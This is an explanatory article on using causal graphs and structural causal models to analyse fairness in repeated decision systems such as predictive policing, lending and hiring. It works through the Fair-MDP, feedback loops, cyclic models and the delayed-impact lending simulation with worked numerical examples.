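# Causal graphs for analysing fairness in decision systems with feedback

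## Decisions that change the people they judge, and the causal tools for studying them

Lenders, employers, hospitals, police forces and recommendation services repeatedly make the same kind of decision, and each round changes the people they will judge in the next, or the records about those people. For example, a borrower who defaults gets a lower credit score, which counts against them in their next application. Research on fairness in dynamical systems studies how such feedback affects groups that differ in race, sex or another sensitive attribute. One of its tools is the causal graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, in which no path of arrows returns to its start. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) proposes causal graphs as a common way to describe these systems, compare models of them and try out new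 decision rules.

Predictive policing is a simple example of feedback. Software uses records of past incidents to forecast where crime will occur. The police department sends patrols there, the patrols record the incidents they find, and those incidents enter the next forecast. Since officers can only discover crime in places they visit, the records depend on where they patrol as well as where crime occurs.

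In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the algorithm published by PredPol, a large American predictive-policing vendor, on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They also estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and a synthetic population of the city. Estimated use was fairly even across Oakland and racial groups, yet the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. The algorithm would have targeted black residents for policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents. They then simulated feedback by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and feeding the extra records back into it. The forecasts increasingly concentrated on the places already under scrutiny.

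The study gives stronger evidence about a mechanism than about any actual city. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, pointed out that the study used no predictions from a deployed system, and that few independent reviews exist because vendors have not released their raw data. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and reported about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour with the software as without it. That comparison does not rule out a loop, because human analysts often work from the same records as the software. Critics also objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum replied, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that she and Isaac chose drug crime because an independent survey of it exists, and that the loop would make even initially representative data unrepresentative.

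The last claim has a proof in a stylised model. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, imagined one officer, two districts and an urn with n₁ balls for incidents on record in district 1 and n₂ for district 2. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the matching district. If an incident turns up there, which happens with probability λ₁ or λ₂, the officer adds a ball for that district. The probability that the next new ball belongs to district 1 is therefore

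n₁λ₁ / (n₁λ₁ + n₂λ₂)

while district 1's true share of crime is λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂). The counts n₁ and n₂ have no business in the answer, and they compound. With equal crime rates, the long-run division of patrols is a random draw whose distribution depends only on the starting counts, so the department never learns that the districts are alike. With rates of 10% and 11%, every patrol eventually goes to the second district. On the Oakland data, the estimated rates in the two districts with the most recorded incidents would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, and the simulated urn settled on 100%.

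Reports from residents weaken the drift but do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered incidents in proportion to patrol frequency. If officers visit a district 90% of the time, the department drops 90% of the incidents they discover there. In the model, this restores the true ratio, assuming that discoveries and reports both track actual crime. Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy may fail if that assumption is false.

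If the two districts have crime rates of 10% and 11% and the department starts from an accurate record, the second district correctly receives about 52% of patrol time on the first day, and an auditor would see nothing wrong. The failure develops as the department repeatedly assigns patrols using a record that earlier patrols helped produce. An audit a few years later that compared patrols with recorded crime would still find close agreement, because the patrols produced the record.

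### Two fairness criteria for a single round

The standard formal criteria apply to one round of decisions. Let T = 1 mean that a bank grants a loan, let A be the sensitive attribute, with groups 0 and 1, and let Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend at the same rate in both groups:

P(T=1 | A=0) = P(T=1 | A=1)

Equal opportunity requires the same rate among those applicants who would repay:

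P(T=1 | Y=1, A=0) = P(T=1 | Y=1, A=1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the second criterion, equal opportunity, because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. A bank can satisfy parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. If repayment rates differ between the groups, parity also rules out a perfect predictor of repayment, which equal opportunity allows.

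Both criteria depend only on the joint distribution of A, T and Y. Hardt and colleagues proved that no such criterion can distinguish certain systems whose variables depend on one another in different ways, even where intuitions about their fairness differ. Neither criterion accounts for how the loan later affects the borrower. Y is also missing for refused applicants, because the bank never finds out whether they would have repaid. In the lecture *Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Zemel (2019), a co-author of the 2020 paper, warned that a classifier trained on such records inherits the bias of the decisions behind them. Asking what would have happened under other decisions requires a different vocabulary.

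### A loan as a causal model

Suppose a bank records three variables for each applicant. X is the credit score, simplified to high or low, and T is the loan decision. In this example, Y is an outcome that the loan can change, with Y = 1 if the applicant has no overdue debt a year later. The score influences the decision, and both influence the outcome, so the causal graph has the arrows X → T, X → Y and T → Y.

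A structural causal model adds a function for each variable:

X = f_X(U_X)
T = f_T(X, U_T)
Y = f_Y(T, X, U_Y)

The U's are noise terms, also called exogenous variables. They represent everything outside the model that makes two people with the same recorded causes differ. U_Y, for example, might include an illness, a lost job or a generous relative. These terms are the model's only source of randomness, and once they have values, the functions determine the rest. In each equation, the right side determines the left and not the reverse, so rearranging the last equation would not make later debt a cause of the loan.

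Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that a causal graph's assumptions lie in the arrows left out. Drawing an arrow allows for an effect of any size, including none, while omitting one assumes there is no direct effect. The graph above also leaves the noise terms unconnected, which makes the strong assumption that nothing unrecorded influences both the bank's decision and the applicant's later debts.

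Now some invented figures for 1,000 applicants:

| Credit score | Applicants | Received a loan | Free of overdue debt, with loan | Free of overdue debt, without loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 400 | 90% | 80% |
| Low | 500 | 100 | 40% | 60% |

Of the 500 borrowers, 360 with high scores and 40 with low scores end the year free of overdue debt, so E[Y | T=1], the average outcome among people who received loans, is 0.80. The average among people the bank refused is 0.64, which makes lending look beneficial.

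The quantity E[Y | do(T=1)] is the average outcome if the bank lent to everyone. An intervention, written do(...), sets a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes. In the model, do(T=1) replaces the function f_T with the constant 1 and deletes the arrow from X to T, but doesn't change f_X or f_Y. Half the borrowers would then have low scores, and the average outcome would be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65. If the bank lent to no one, the average would be 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70. Lending to everyone therefore gives a worse average outcome than lending to no one, even though borrowers in the data do better than non-borrowers.

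An intervention can treat people differently. Creager and colleagues use the term "policy intervention" for one that replaces the decision rule f_T and leaves every other function unchanged. For example, lending to all high scorers and no low scorers would yield 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75, which is better than either blanket policy. Most questions about fairer lending or hiring rules are questions about policy interventions.

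### Confounding and the back-door criterion

The gap between 0.80 and 0.65 is due to confounding: the credit score is a common cause of the loan and the outcome, so borrowers were likelier to stay out of trouble before anyone lent them anything. The calculation that removed it is the adjustment formula:

P(Y=y | do(T=t)) = Σₓ P(Y=y | T=t, X=x) P(X=x)

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, derive the adjustment formula from two quantities that the intervention does not change. Changing how the bank decides affects neither the distribution of applicants' scores, P(X), nor how debt responds to a given score and loan, P(Y | T, X). In the altered model the loan no longer depends on the score, so the overall result is the average of the score-specific results, weighted by how common each score is. Both P(X) and P(Y | T, X) can be estimated from ordinary records.

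The back-door criterion uses the graph alone to determine which variables can take the place of X. A set of variables satisfies the criterion for the effect of T on Y if no member of the set is a descendant of T and the set blocks every path between T and Y that has an arrow into T. In the loan example, the only such path is T ← X → Y, and holding X fixed blocks it. Holding a variable fixed normally blocks a path that runs through it. But where two arrows on the path meet head to head at a variable, the path is already blocked, and holding that variable or one of its descendants fixed can unblock it.

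The rule against adjusting for descendants of the decision is important in systems with feedback. Suppose an analyst studying a loan decision adjusts for the credit score six months later. The loan has already changed that score, so comparing people with equal later scores removes part of the loan's effect and may introduce new bias. The later score is still a legitimate control when studying the next decision.

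Researchers do not always need to record every common cause. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a drug study that omitted socioeconomic status, which influenced both who took the drug and how much they weighed. Weight also influenced recovery. Because status affected recovery only through weight, adjusting for weight was enough to estimate the drug's effect.

### When the records settle the answer

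A causal quantity is identifiable if the graph and unlimited data would determine its value, and unidentified otherwise. In Pearl's definition, a quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed data also give the same value for the quantity.

The loan figures show how this can fail. Suppose the bank had lost its credit scores and knew only that half of applicants received loans and that 80% of borrowers and 64% of the rest stayed free of overdue debt. The credit score is now a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause. The model above fits these facts, and in it universal lending gives 0.65. A model in which loans have no effect and the bank picked safer people also fits, but in that model universal lending gives the overall average, 0.72. A third model, in which the bank lent at random and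 loans help, gives 0.80. Data on more applicants would not help to choose among the three, because all three imply the same values for every frequency the bank could count.

Pearl notes that if the graph has no cycles and the noise terms are independent, all causal effects of interventions are identifiable. With hidden confounders, some effects remain identifiable and others do not, depending on the graph. The data cannot confirm that the graph is correct. Pearl argues that causal assumptions are untestable in principle without experimental control, though a set of them together may imply patterns that the data can contradict. He also notes that sensitivity to these assumptions does not decrease as the sample grows.

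### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, from lowest to highest: association, intervention and counterfactuals. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) restates the rule that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

A lender might ask what share of its borrowers are free of overdue debt a year later. This is an association question, which the lender can answer from its records, and in the example the answer is 80%. The corresponding intervention question is what share of applicants would be free of overdue debt a year later if the lender lent to all of them. Answering that requires either an experiment or records combined with a defensible causal graph, and the answer in the example is 65%.

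A counterfactual question concerns what would have happened to the same person, given what was observed, if something had been different. Suppose an applicant with a low score received a loan and fell behind on her debts. Would she have stayed clear of trouble if the bank had refused her? In the table, 60% of low scorers fall behind with a loan and 60% stay clear without one, so between 20% and 60% of low scorers would do both. A refusal would therefore have spared between one third and all of the people like her.

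A randomised trial would not narrow that range. As Wu and Wang explain, randomisation lets us estimate the distribution of outcomes under each treatment separately, but not how one person's two outcomes are related. A fully specified structural model does determine that relationship. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure, which is to infer the person's noise terms from what happened to her, change the decision in the model, and recompute the outcome with the same noise terms. This requires knowing the functions themselves, whereas the adjustment formula needed only the graph.

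Fairness research often involves this third level. Counterfactual fairness, for instance, compares a person's decision with the one the same person would have received as a member of another group. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) treats identification for interventions as too weak a standard for fairness queries in general, because such queries can combine outcomes from conflicting interventions.

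### Dynamic fairness before 2020

Economists had modelled the long-run effects of affirmative action since the early 1990s. Computer scientists began studying long-term fairness later, largely one domain at a time. Ensign and colleagues used an urn to model predictive policing. Liu and colleagues (2018) followed credit scores through a single round of loans. Hu and Chen (2018) modelled hiring as a temporary labour market feeding a permanent one. In their model, workers from a disadvantaged group pay more to acquire skills, so they invest less and end up with worse reputations. Their intervention equalised hiring in the temporary market only. Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) studied services, such as speech recognition, whose users leave when the service works badly for them. A poorly served minority then shrinks over time, and overall accuracy can improve as it does. Bountouridis and colleagues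 (2019) built a simulator for news recommendation.

The mathematics varied as much as the subject matter. Tang and colleagues survey urn models, one-step feedback models and several kinds of reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a decision rule from the rewards its actions bring. Results were hard to transfer from one model to another. In the urn model, feedback runs through the records while true crime stays constant. In the lending model, it runs through the applicants' own scores. In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, it runs through the size of each group, and the algorithm has no data on group membership. Comparing an urn with a system of labour-market equations does not show whether a remedy for one would work in the other.

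Creager and colleagues (2020) were surprised that the methods in this literature were "quite disparate", because the papers followed a similar outline. Each models the dynamics of some domain, shows that a baseline decision rule leads to unfairness over time, and offers a fairer rule. Causal graphs were already familiar in research on one-off decisions but uncommon in research on sequences of them. The 2020 paper rewrote several of the existing models as structural causal models, representing differences in their assumptions as differences in arrows and functions, and every proposed remedy as a policy intervention. Researchers can simulate a remedy if the functions are known; otherwise, the graph can guide an estimate of its effect from records produced under an older rule. The paper did not endorse any particular model of lending or definition of fairness.

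The proposal shares the limitations of causal graphs. Zemel's lecture listed first that these graphs guarantee nothing if their assumptions are wrong, with unobserved confounding a special concern. It added that complex models produce tangled graphs, which non-experts may struggle to read. Feedback also creates a problem, because causal graphs cannot contain cycles. Patrols produce records and records direct patrols, so the graph needs a separate copy of every variable for each day to avoid a cycle.

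## How a feedback loop is drawn as an acyclic graph

Unrolling a causal graph means giving each variable a separate copy for each time step, so that feedback does not create a cycle. If a lender assesses the same people every year, this year's score and loan influence next year's score. No arrow points back in time, so no path can return to its start. Unrolling is older than research on algorithmic fairness. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, traces it to dynamic Bayesian networks, a family of graphical models for sequences.

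### A minimal model of repeated decisions

Creager and colleagues call their simplest unrolled model the Fair-MDP. The name comes from the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The Fair-MDP has four equations, with k counting the rounds from zero:

A = f_A(U_A)
X₀ = f_X₀(A, U_X₀)
Tₖ = f_T(Xₖ, A, U_Tₖ)
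Xₖ₊₁ = f_X(Xₖ, Tₖ, A, U_Xₖ₊₁)

The first equation sets a person's group, and the second sets their starting state, such as a credit score, which may depend on the group. In each round, the institution makes a decision using the current state and possibly the group. The last equation computes the next state from the current state, the decision and the group. The final state is the reward, which a good decision rule should raise.

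Three rounds of lending involve eight variables (the group, four scores and three decisions) and 16 arrows, excluding the noise terms. There are only four functions, because f_T and f_X are the same in every round. This assumes that neither the lender's rule nor the way scores respond to loans changes over time.

The sensitive attribute A has no time index because the decisions cannot change it, but it has an arrow into every score and every decision. A lender might apply a different standard to each group in any round, or charge one group more, so that the same loan improves its members' scores less. If A pointed only at the starting score, the model would exclude both possibilities.

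Because of these arrows, the Fair-MDP is not quite a Markov decision process. Suppose two applicants both have a score of 600 today, but last year one had 700 and the other had 500. In a Markov decision process whose state is the score, last year's score would not help to predict next year's once today's score is known. In the Fair-MDP it can help, because past scores carry information about a person's group, and the group influences the next score. Within a single group, past scores add nothing to the prediction, so the process becomes a Markov decision process once the analyst holds A fixed.

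### Three rounds with a threshold rule

Creager and colleagues describe how the model can produce a feedback loop. One group starts with higher scores, the institution favours everyone above a threshold, and favourable decisions raise scores while unfavourable ones lower them. As an invented example, suppose each group has four people, with scores of 580, 610, 630 and 660 in group 1 and 540, 570, 590 and 620 in group 0. The lender grants a loan to anyone with a score above 600. A loan adds 20 points to a person's score, and a refusal takes away 20.

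| | Group 1 average | Group 0 average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 620 | 580 | 40 |
| After round 1 | 630 | 570 | 60 |
| After round 2 | 640 | 560 | 80 |
| After round 3 | 650 | 550 | 100 |

The gap more than doubles, although the lender never uses A and a loan has the same effect in both groups. The divergence comes entirely from the starting scores. The lender approves 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0 in every round, so an auditor who tracked only approval rates would see a constant disparity while the scores moved apart. The gap between the two people nearest the threshold, who start at 590 and 610, grows from 20 points to 140.

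Lowering the threshold to 560 is a policy intervention. The lender then approves everyone in group 1 and three of the four people in group 0. After three rounds, group 1 averages 680 and group 0 averages 610. Group 0 ends 60 points higher than under the old rule, but the gap still grows from 40 to 70. Whether the new rule is fairer depends on whether one cares about the worse-off group's average or the gap between the groups. The example assumes that every loan helps, which would not hold in a lending model with defaults.

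Now suppose that a loan adds only 10 points for members of group 0, perhaps because lenders charge them more. The arrow from A to later scores represents this difference. Under the original threshold, group 0 would finish at 542.5 instead of 550, and people from different groups with the same initial score and the same decision would end up with different scores.

### What a missing arrow means

The Fair-MDP has no arrow from X₀ to X₂, which assumes that an old score affects later ones only through what happened in between. Among people in the same group with the same score and the same decision this year, the distribution of next year's scores should therefore not depend on last year's score. A lender could check whether this holds. If it does not, the graph may need another arrow, or something unrecorded may persist from year to year, such as a chronic illness that keeps depressing a person's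 score. Such a persistent factor would violate the assumption that the noise terms of different rounds are independent.

A missing arrow rules out only a direct effect. When Creager and colleagues extend a one-round lending model to several rounds, they draw no arrow from group membership, A, to any score after the first. They assume that two people with the same score, decision and repayment outcome receive the same next score, whatever their group. Group membership still influences later scores, because A has arrows to every decision and repayment outcome, and these help determine the scores.

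### Three published models redrawn

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto and colleagues, 2018) models departing users. Creager and colleagues redraw one round of this model as a chain. The expected size of each group determines its share of the users. The users' data determine the classifier, the classifier's predictions determine each group's error rate, and the error rates determine the expected group sizes in the next round. Since the company does not know who belongs to which group, it cannot observe the groups' error rates.

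The company may notice nothing, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a speech recogniser has 900 majority users with an error rate of 5% and 100 minority users with an error rate of 30%, so the overall error rate is 7.5%. Half of the minority users then leave, and the error rate for those who remain rises to 35% because the training data now contain fewer voices like theirs. The overall error rate still falls to 6.6%.

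The decision in this graph is the learning algorithm rather than a decision about an individual user. The 2018 paper proposes training the classifier to do well under the worst possible assignment of users to groups, given a minimum group size. In the graph, this is a policy intervention on the function that turns data into a classifier. The graph also shows an assumption of the model. Group sizes change from round to round, but no arrow enters the distribution of features and labels within a group, so a user whom the software mishears can stay or leave but cannot start speaking differently in order to be understood. Creager and colleagues suggest interventions on the within-group distribution, on the number of newcomers and on how errors cause users to leave, though they ran no experiments on this model.

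Two graphs represent Hu and Chen's labour market at different scales. The large-scale graph alternates between the state of the market and cohorts of workers who enter at the same time. The market state consists of wages, each group's reputation and the proportion of good workers in each group. It influences the workers' choices, and the results of those choices affect the next market state. The small-scale graph follows one worker from ability and the cost of training, through investment, qualification and effort, to job outcomes and a personal reputation. In the large-scale graph, cohorts influence one another only through the market. If parents' earnings paid for their children's training, the graph would need an arrow from one cohort to another, and equalising reputations might no longer be enough.

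Mouzannar and colleagues (2019) modelled lending at the level of populations. The lender's selection rate in a group affects how common qualified applicants are in that group in the next round. As Creager and colleagues point out, the decisions do not affect recipients' future well-being, so the graph has no arrow from a person's loan to that person's later state. Omitting that arrow may suit a model of successive generations, but the model cannot represent how a default leaves a borrower worse off.

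### People who affect one another

The Fair-MDP describes a single person. A population is many copies of it with no arrows between them, so one applicant's loan cannot change another's score. All three redrawn models break this condition. A user's departure changes the data that train the classifier for everyone else, a worker's performance changes the group's reputation, and a lender's choices among current applicants change the next applicants. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

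If the functions are known, adding a shared variable such as group reputation to the graph is enough to simulate interference, but measuring interference is harder. Suppose a government pays employers to hire randomly chosen members of a group with a poor reputation, and researchers compare these workers with members who were not chosen. The comparison shows how a job affects one worker, but not how the programme affects the group's reputation, because both sets of workers share that reputation. Changing it may have been the programme's whole purpose. Records on thousands of workers in one market still cover only one history of that market, so to estimate the effect of reputation, researchers would need several separate markets or long records of one market, along with assumptions about what else changed.

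### Five places where a decision can feed back

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts feedback loops by the part of the decision process that the decision changes. Its five categories cover every example in the review, and all five can occur together in lending. The Fair-MDP, as a single template, omits much of what these categories cover.

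| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending | Place in the Fair-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes up for a decision | People in a group with many refusals stop applying | None, since the population is fixed |
| Individual | A person's actual characteristics | A loan changes the borrower's ability to repay | X, if X is the actual characteristic |
| Feature | A person's recorded characteristics | Repayment raises the credit score | X, if X is the record |
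| Model | The data behind the next decision rule | The lender learns about repayment only from borrowers | None, since f_T never changes |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default likelier | None, since there is no separate outcome |

An analyst can represent each missing loop by adding variables. In the redrawn model of Hashimoto and colleagues, for instance, the classifier creates both a sampling loop and a model loop. Distinguishing the individual loop from the feature loop takes more care, because an arrow from Tₖ to Xₖ₊₁ fits both. A better credit file could repair the harm if a refusal damages only the file, but not if the refusal makes the person lose a business. The graph needs separate variables for the person's real circumstances and their record, because a single X cannot represent this difference.

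Pagan and colleagues note that the literature often blurs this distinction, particularly where people respond strategically to a decision rule. An applicant who learns that a college relies on a test may become better prepared for college or may only get better at the test. Many papers assume that the decision changes people's qualifications when they mean that it changes only their observable features.

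The kind of loop also affects whether feedback does harm. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users and a system that decides whether to recommend one item to each user. In the sampling loop, users who did not receive the recommendation left, and the probability that a replacement came from a given group equalled that group's current share of users. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. In the feature loop, both groups were equally interested on average, but the system at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the records with users' new clicks almost eliminated this bias after 50,000 steps. The feedback corrected the error only because clicks were accurate evidence of interest. In predictive policing, new arrests mostly reflect where police patrolled, so the same kind of updating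 can preserve an error.

### The time step and true cycles

To unroll the loop, the analyst must choose how long each time step lasts. If a lender reviews customers every month and the analyst uses one step per year, then within a step the score influences the decisions and the decisions influence the score, so the graph has a cycle again. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, explain that processes of this kind have an acyclic structure over time, but that cycles can appear when a model only approximates them over time. A monthly step would remove this cycle, but a loan may take years to help or ruin a borrower, and the Fair-MDP lets it affect distant scores only through the next month's score. The analyst would have to add outstanding debt to the state or draw arrows that skip ahead many months.

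Cycles also arise when a model describes only the equilibrium at which a system settles. Suppose that s is the share of a group that acquires a skill, h is the share that employers hire, and each depends on the other:

s = 0.3 + 0.5h
h = 0.5s

The only solution is s = 0.4 and h = 0.2. Unrolling the same equations from a starting point at which employers hire nobody gives s = 0.30 and h = 0.15 in the first round, s = 0.375 and h = 0.1875 in the second, and values that keep getting closer to the solution after that. The equations can also be used to calculate the effect of an intervention. If a law fixes h at 0.4, this value replaces the second equation, and s becomes 0.5. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) shows how, under certain conditions, the equilibrium of a system of differential equations yields a causal model without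 time in which interventions keep their meaning.

Other cyclic models may have no solution or more than one. Bongers and colleagues give an example with the same form as s = h + 0.1 and h = s, which has no solution. With s = h and h = s, every pair of equal shares is a solution. This second case is a particular problem for research on fairness. Suppose employers hire the share of a group that has the skill, and the next cohort acquires the skill at the rate at which employers hired the last one. A group that starts at 20% then stays there, as does one that starts at 60%. The equilibrium equations are identical for both groups, so the inequality comes entirely from their histories, which the cyclic model omits and the unrolled graph retains.

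An intervention can also turn a cyclic model with one solution into a model with several or none. Bongers and colleagues therefore define a class of "simple" models, which have a unique solution for every subset of their variables, given the others. Simple models may contain cycles, but interventions on them have well-defined results, and their graphs still have an intuitive causal interpretation.

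Kalinin, a materials scientist, takes a stricter view of cycles, arguing that where influences take time to travel, a cycle among variables at one instant results from leaving time out. He still accepts cyclic models as legitimate mathematics. For lending or hiring, the two positions differ little in practice, since both treat the underlying process as acyclic. An equilibrium model is compact and suits questions about where a policy eventually leads, but it omits how long the policy takes to get there. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, calls such models compressed representations of the dynamics over time, and stresses that actions take time to have their effects. Two hiring rules can have the same equilibrium even if one equalises two groups in four years and the other takes forty, a difference that matters greatly to most of the workers involved.

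### Would an ordinary Markov decision process do?

One objection to the Fair-MDP is that it becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the state includes a person's group as well as their score, because the Markov property then holds. Any rule has the same expected final score in either description.

Creager and colleagues largely accept this. They say that researchers usually put all the relevant variables into the state of a Markov decision process, and that methods for these processes can be applied to long-term fairness. But they argue that a causal graph can represent the dynamics inside the state in finer detail, which can help with practical tasks such as estimating a new rule's effects from old data. They illustrate this with the labour-market graph.

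A graph with fewer arrows leaves fewer probabilities to estimate. Suppose a lender has two possible decisions and the state has four yes-or-no variables, such as whether a person has a job, savings, a debt and a good credit record. There are then 16 states and 32 combinations of state and decision. A general Markov decision process needs 15 probabilities to describe the next state for each combination, or 480 in all. Now suppose that each variable's next value depends only on its own current value, one other variable and the decision, and that the four next values are independent given those causes. Each variable then needs eight probabilities, so the whole model needs 32. A lender with modest records could estimate 32 numbers much more reliably than 480. But if the graph omits an arrow that belongs there, the smaller model can be wrong no matter how much data the lender has.

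A Markov decision process can also have this advantage, since its state can be made up of separate variables with a graph of their dependencies. A structural causal model differs more clearly in its functions and noise terms, which let analysts answer counterfactual questions about a particular borrower. A Markov decision process gives only the probability of each next state after a loan and after a refusal.

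## Testing a lending policy when the dynamics are known

If researchers know every function in a structural causal model, they can test a policy by simulation. They draw noise terms for many imaginary people, replace the decision rule and compute the results. Creager and colleagues did this with a lending model from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). Liu, Dean and colleagues wanted to know whether common fairness criteria benefit disadvantaged groups.

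### The lending model

Each person applies for one loan. The group A, the credit score X and the decision T have the same equations as in the first round of the Fair-MDP. The lending model adds an equation for repayment:

Y = f_Y(X, A, U_Y)

A = 1 marks the protected group, and X ranges from 300 to 850. As in the definition of equal opportunity, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay a loan if the bank granted one. The graph has no arrow from T to Y, because the bank's decision determines only whether that repayment or default actually takes place. The consequences follow mechanically:

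| | Bank's profit | New credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Loan, repaid | +1 | X + 75 |
| Loan, default | −4 | X − 150 |
| No loan | 0 | X |

The computer generates a score by drawing U_X at random between 0 and 1 and looking up the score at that point in the group's distribution, so 0.5 gives the median. It then draws U_Y in the same way to generate Y. The applicant would repay if U_Y exceeds 1 − ρ(X, A), where ρ(X, A) is the probability of repayment for people in that group with that score. An applicant with U_Y = 0.3 would repay if this probability were 75% and default if it were 65%. The simulation calculates the bank's average profit per applicant and each group's average change in score, Δ₀ and Δ₁.

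In this model, a refusal does not harm the applicant. Creager and colleagues point out that this may be inaccurate, since going without a loan can itself cause financial trouble. Liu and colleagues argue that the model still captures lost opportunity indirectly, because if the bank wrongly refuses more people in one group, the other group's scores rise relative to that group's.

### Two break-even points

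Let p be an applicant's probability of repaying. The bank's expected profit from the loan is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

which is positive when p is above 0.8. The expected change in the borrower's score is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive when p is above two thirds.

When the probability of repayment is above 80%, the loan benefits both sides on average. Between two thirds and 80%, it raises the borrower's expected score but loses the bank money. At 75%, for example, the score rises by 18.75 points on average and the bank loses 0.25. Below two thirds, both sides lose on average. At 50%, the score falls by an average of 37.5 points and the bank loses 1.5. Lending beyond the profitable point can therefore help a group only in the middle band.

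Liu and colleagues assume that the bank always has a higher break-even point than the borrower, because a lender loses the whole amount in a default but earns only interest on a repaid loan. Under that assumption, they prove that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score. The proof holds for any constants that satisfy the assumption, but the band between the two break-even points depends on the constants chosen. If a default lowered the borrower's score by 300 points instead of 150, both break-even points would be 80% and the band would vanish. With a still larger penalty, some profitable loans would lower the borrower's expected score.

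The break-even probability also depends on the limits of the scale. WhyNot, a Python package that includes this model, keeps every score between 300 and 850. A borrower at 820 can therefore gain only 30 points by repaying but still lose 150 by defaulting, which raises the break-even probability to 83%. The two-thirds figure holds only for scores from 450 to 775.

### From single loans to a whole group

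A hypothetical group has five applicants, whose chances of repaying are 95%, 85%, 75%, 50% and 20%. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

| Loans granted | Last borrower's chance of repaying | Bank's total expected profit | Group's average score change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.75 | +12.75 |
| 2 | 85% | 1.00 | +21.00 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.75 | +24.75 |
| 4 | 50% | −0.75 | +17.25 |
| 5 | 20% | −3.75 | −3.75 |

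Profit peaks at two loans and the group's average score at three. Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome curve" for the relation between a group's approval rate and the change in its average score. In their terms, a policy causes "relative harm" if the group's average score ends up lower than under profit maximisation, as it does here with four loans, and "active harm" if the average score falls below its starting value, as it does with five. Refusals leave scores unchanged in the model, so a group that suffers active harm would have had a higher average score if the bank had refused everyone in it.

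### Fairness criteria as policy interventions

Liu and colleagues compare three lending rules. Each rule sets thresholds τ₀ and τ₁ for the two groups to maximise profit, but the rules differ in which pairs of thresholds they allow. The maximum-profit rule allows any pair. Demographic parity allows only pairs that give both groups the same approval rate, and equal opportunity allows only pairs that give applicants who would repay the same approval rate in both groups.

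Testing any of these rules is a policy intervention on f_T, which research on causal paths calls a soft intervention. If π_DP is the demographic-parity rule and π_MP the maximum-profit rule, parity causes active harm to the protected group when

E[Δ₁ | do(f_T → π_DP)] < 0

and relative harm when

E[Δ₁ | do(f_T → π_DP)] < E[Δ₁ | do(f_T → π_MP)]

Liu and colleagues proved that both fairness criteria can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Parity is most dangerous when the protected group is small, because the bank then has little reason to change its approval rate for the majority and instead raises the minority's rate to match. If the majority's rate were 60%, the five applicants in the table would receive three loans, the best result for their group, but at 100% they would receive five and suffer active harm.

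Equal opportunity can also cause overlending. It can reduce lending to the protected group if the profit-maximising bank already lends to a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other. Liu and colleagues attribute this to high inequality within the protected group. They identify conditions under which equal opportunity avoids harm that parity causes, but also cases where parity helps and equal opportunity harms, so neither criterion is better in general.

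Their simulation used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with black borrowers as 18% of the population and white borrowers as 82%. With the constants above, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers. The maximum-profit and equal-opportunity rules did not, and had similar effects on that group. Liu and colleagues then raised the bank's loss on a default from 4 to 10 without changing anything about the borrowers. This raised the bank's break-even point to about 91%, which made it more cautious with everyone, and none of the rules caused active harm.

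Liu and colleagues also suggest dropping the fairness criterion and directly maximising the protected group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the table, a bank willing to give up 0.25 in profit would grant the third loan but not the fourth. This approach requires an accurate model of how loans change scores, because without one the bank could not distinguish the third applicant from the fourth.

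### Whether repayment depends on group

The theorems assume that the score contains all the information relevant to repayment, so two people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. The simulation uses a separate repayment curve for each group, because repayment rates in the data differ between groups at the same score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this change when they describe the simulation. Creager and colleagues also note this difference between the original analysis and the code, and they follow the code.

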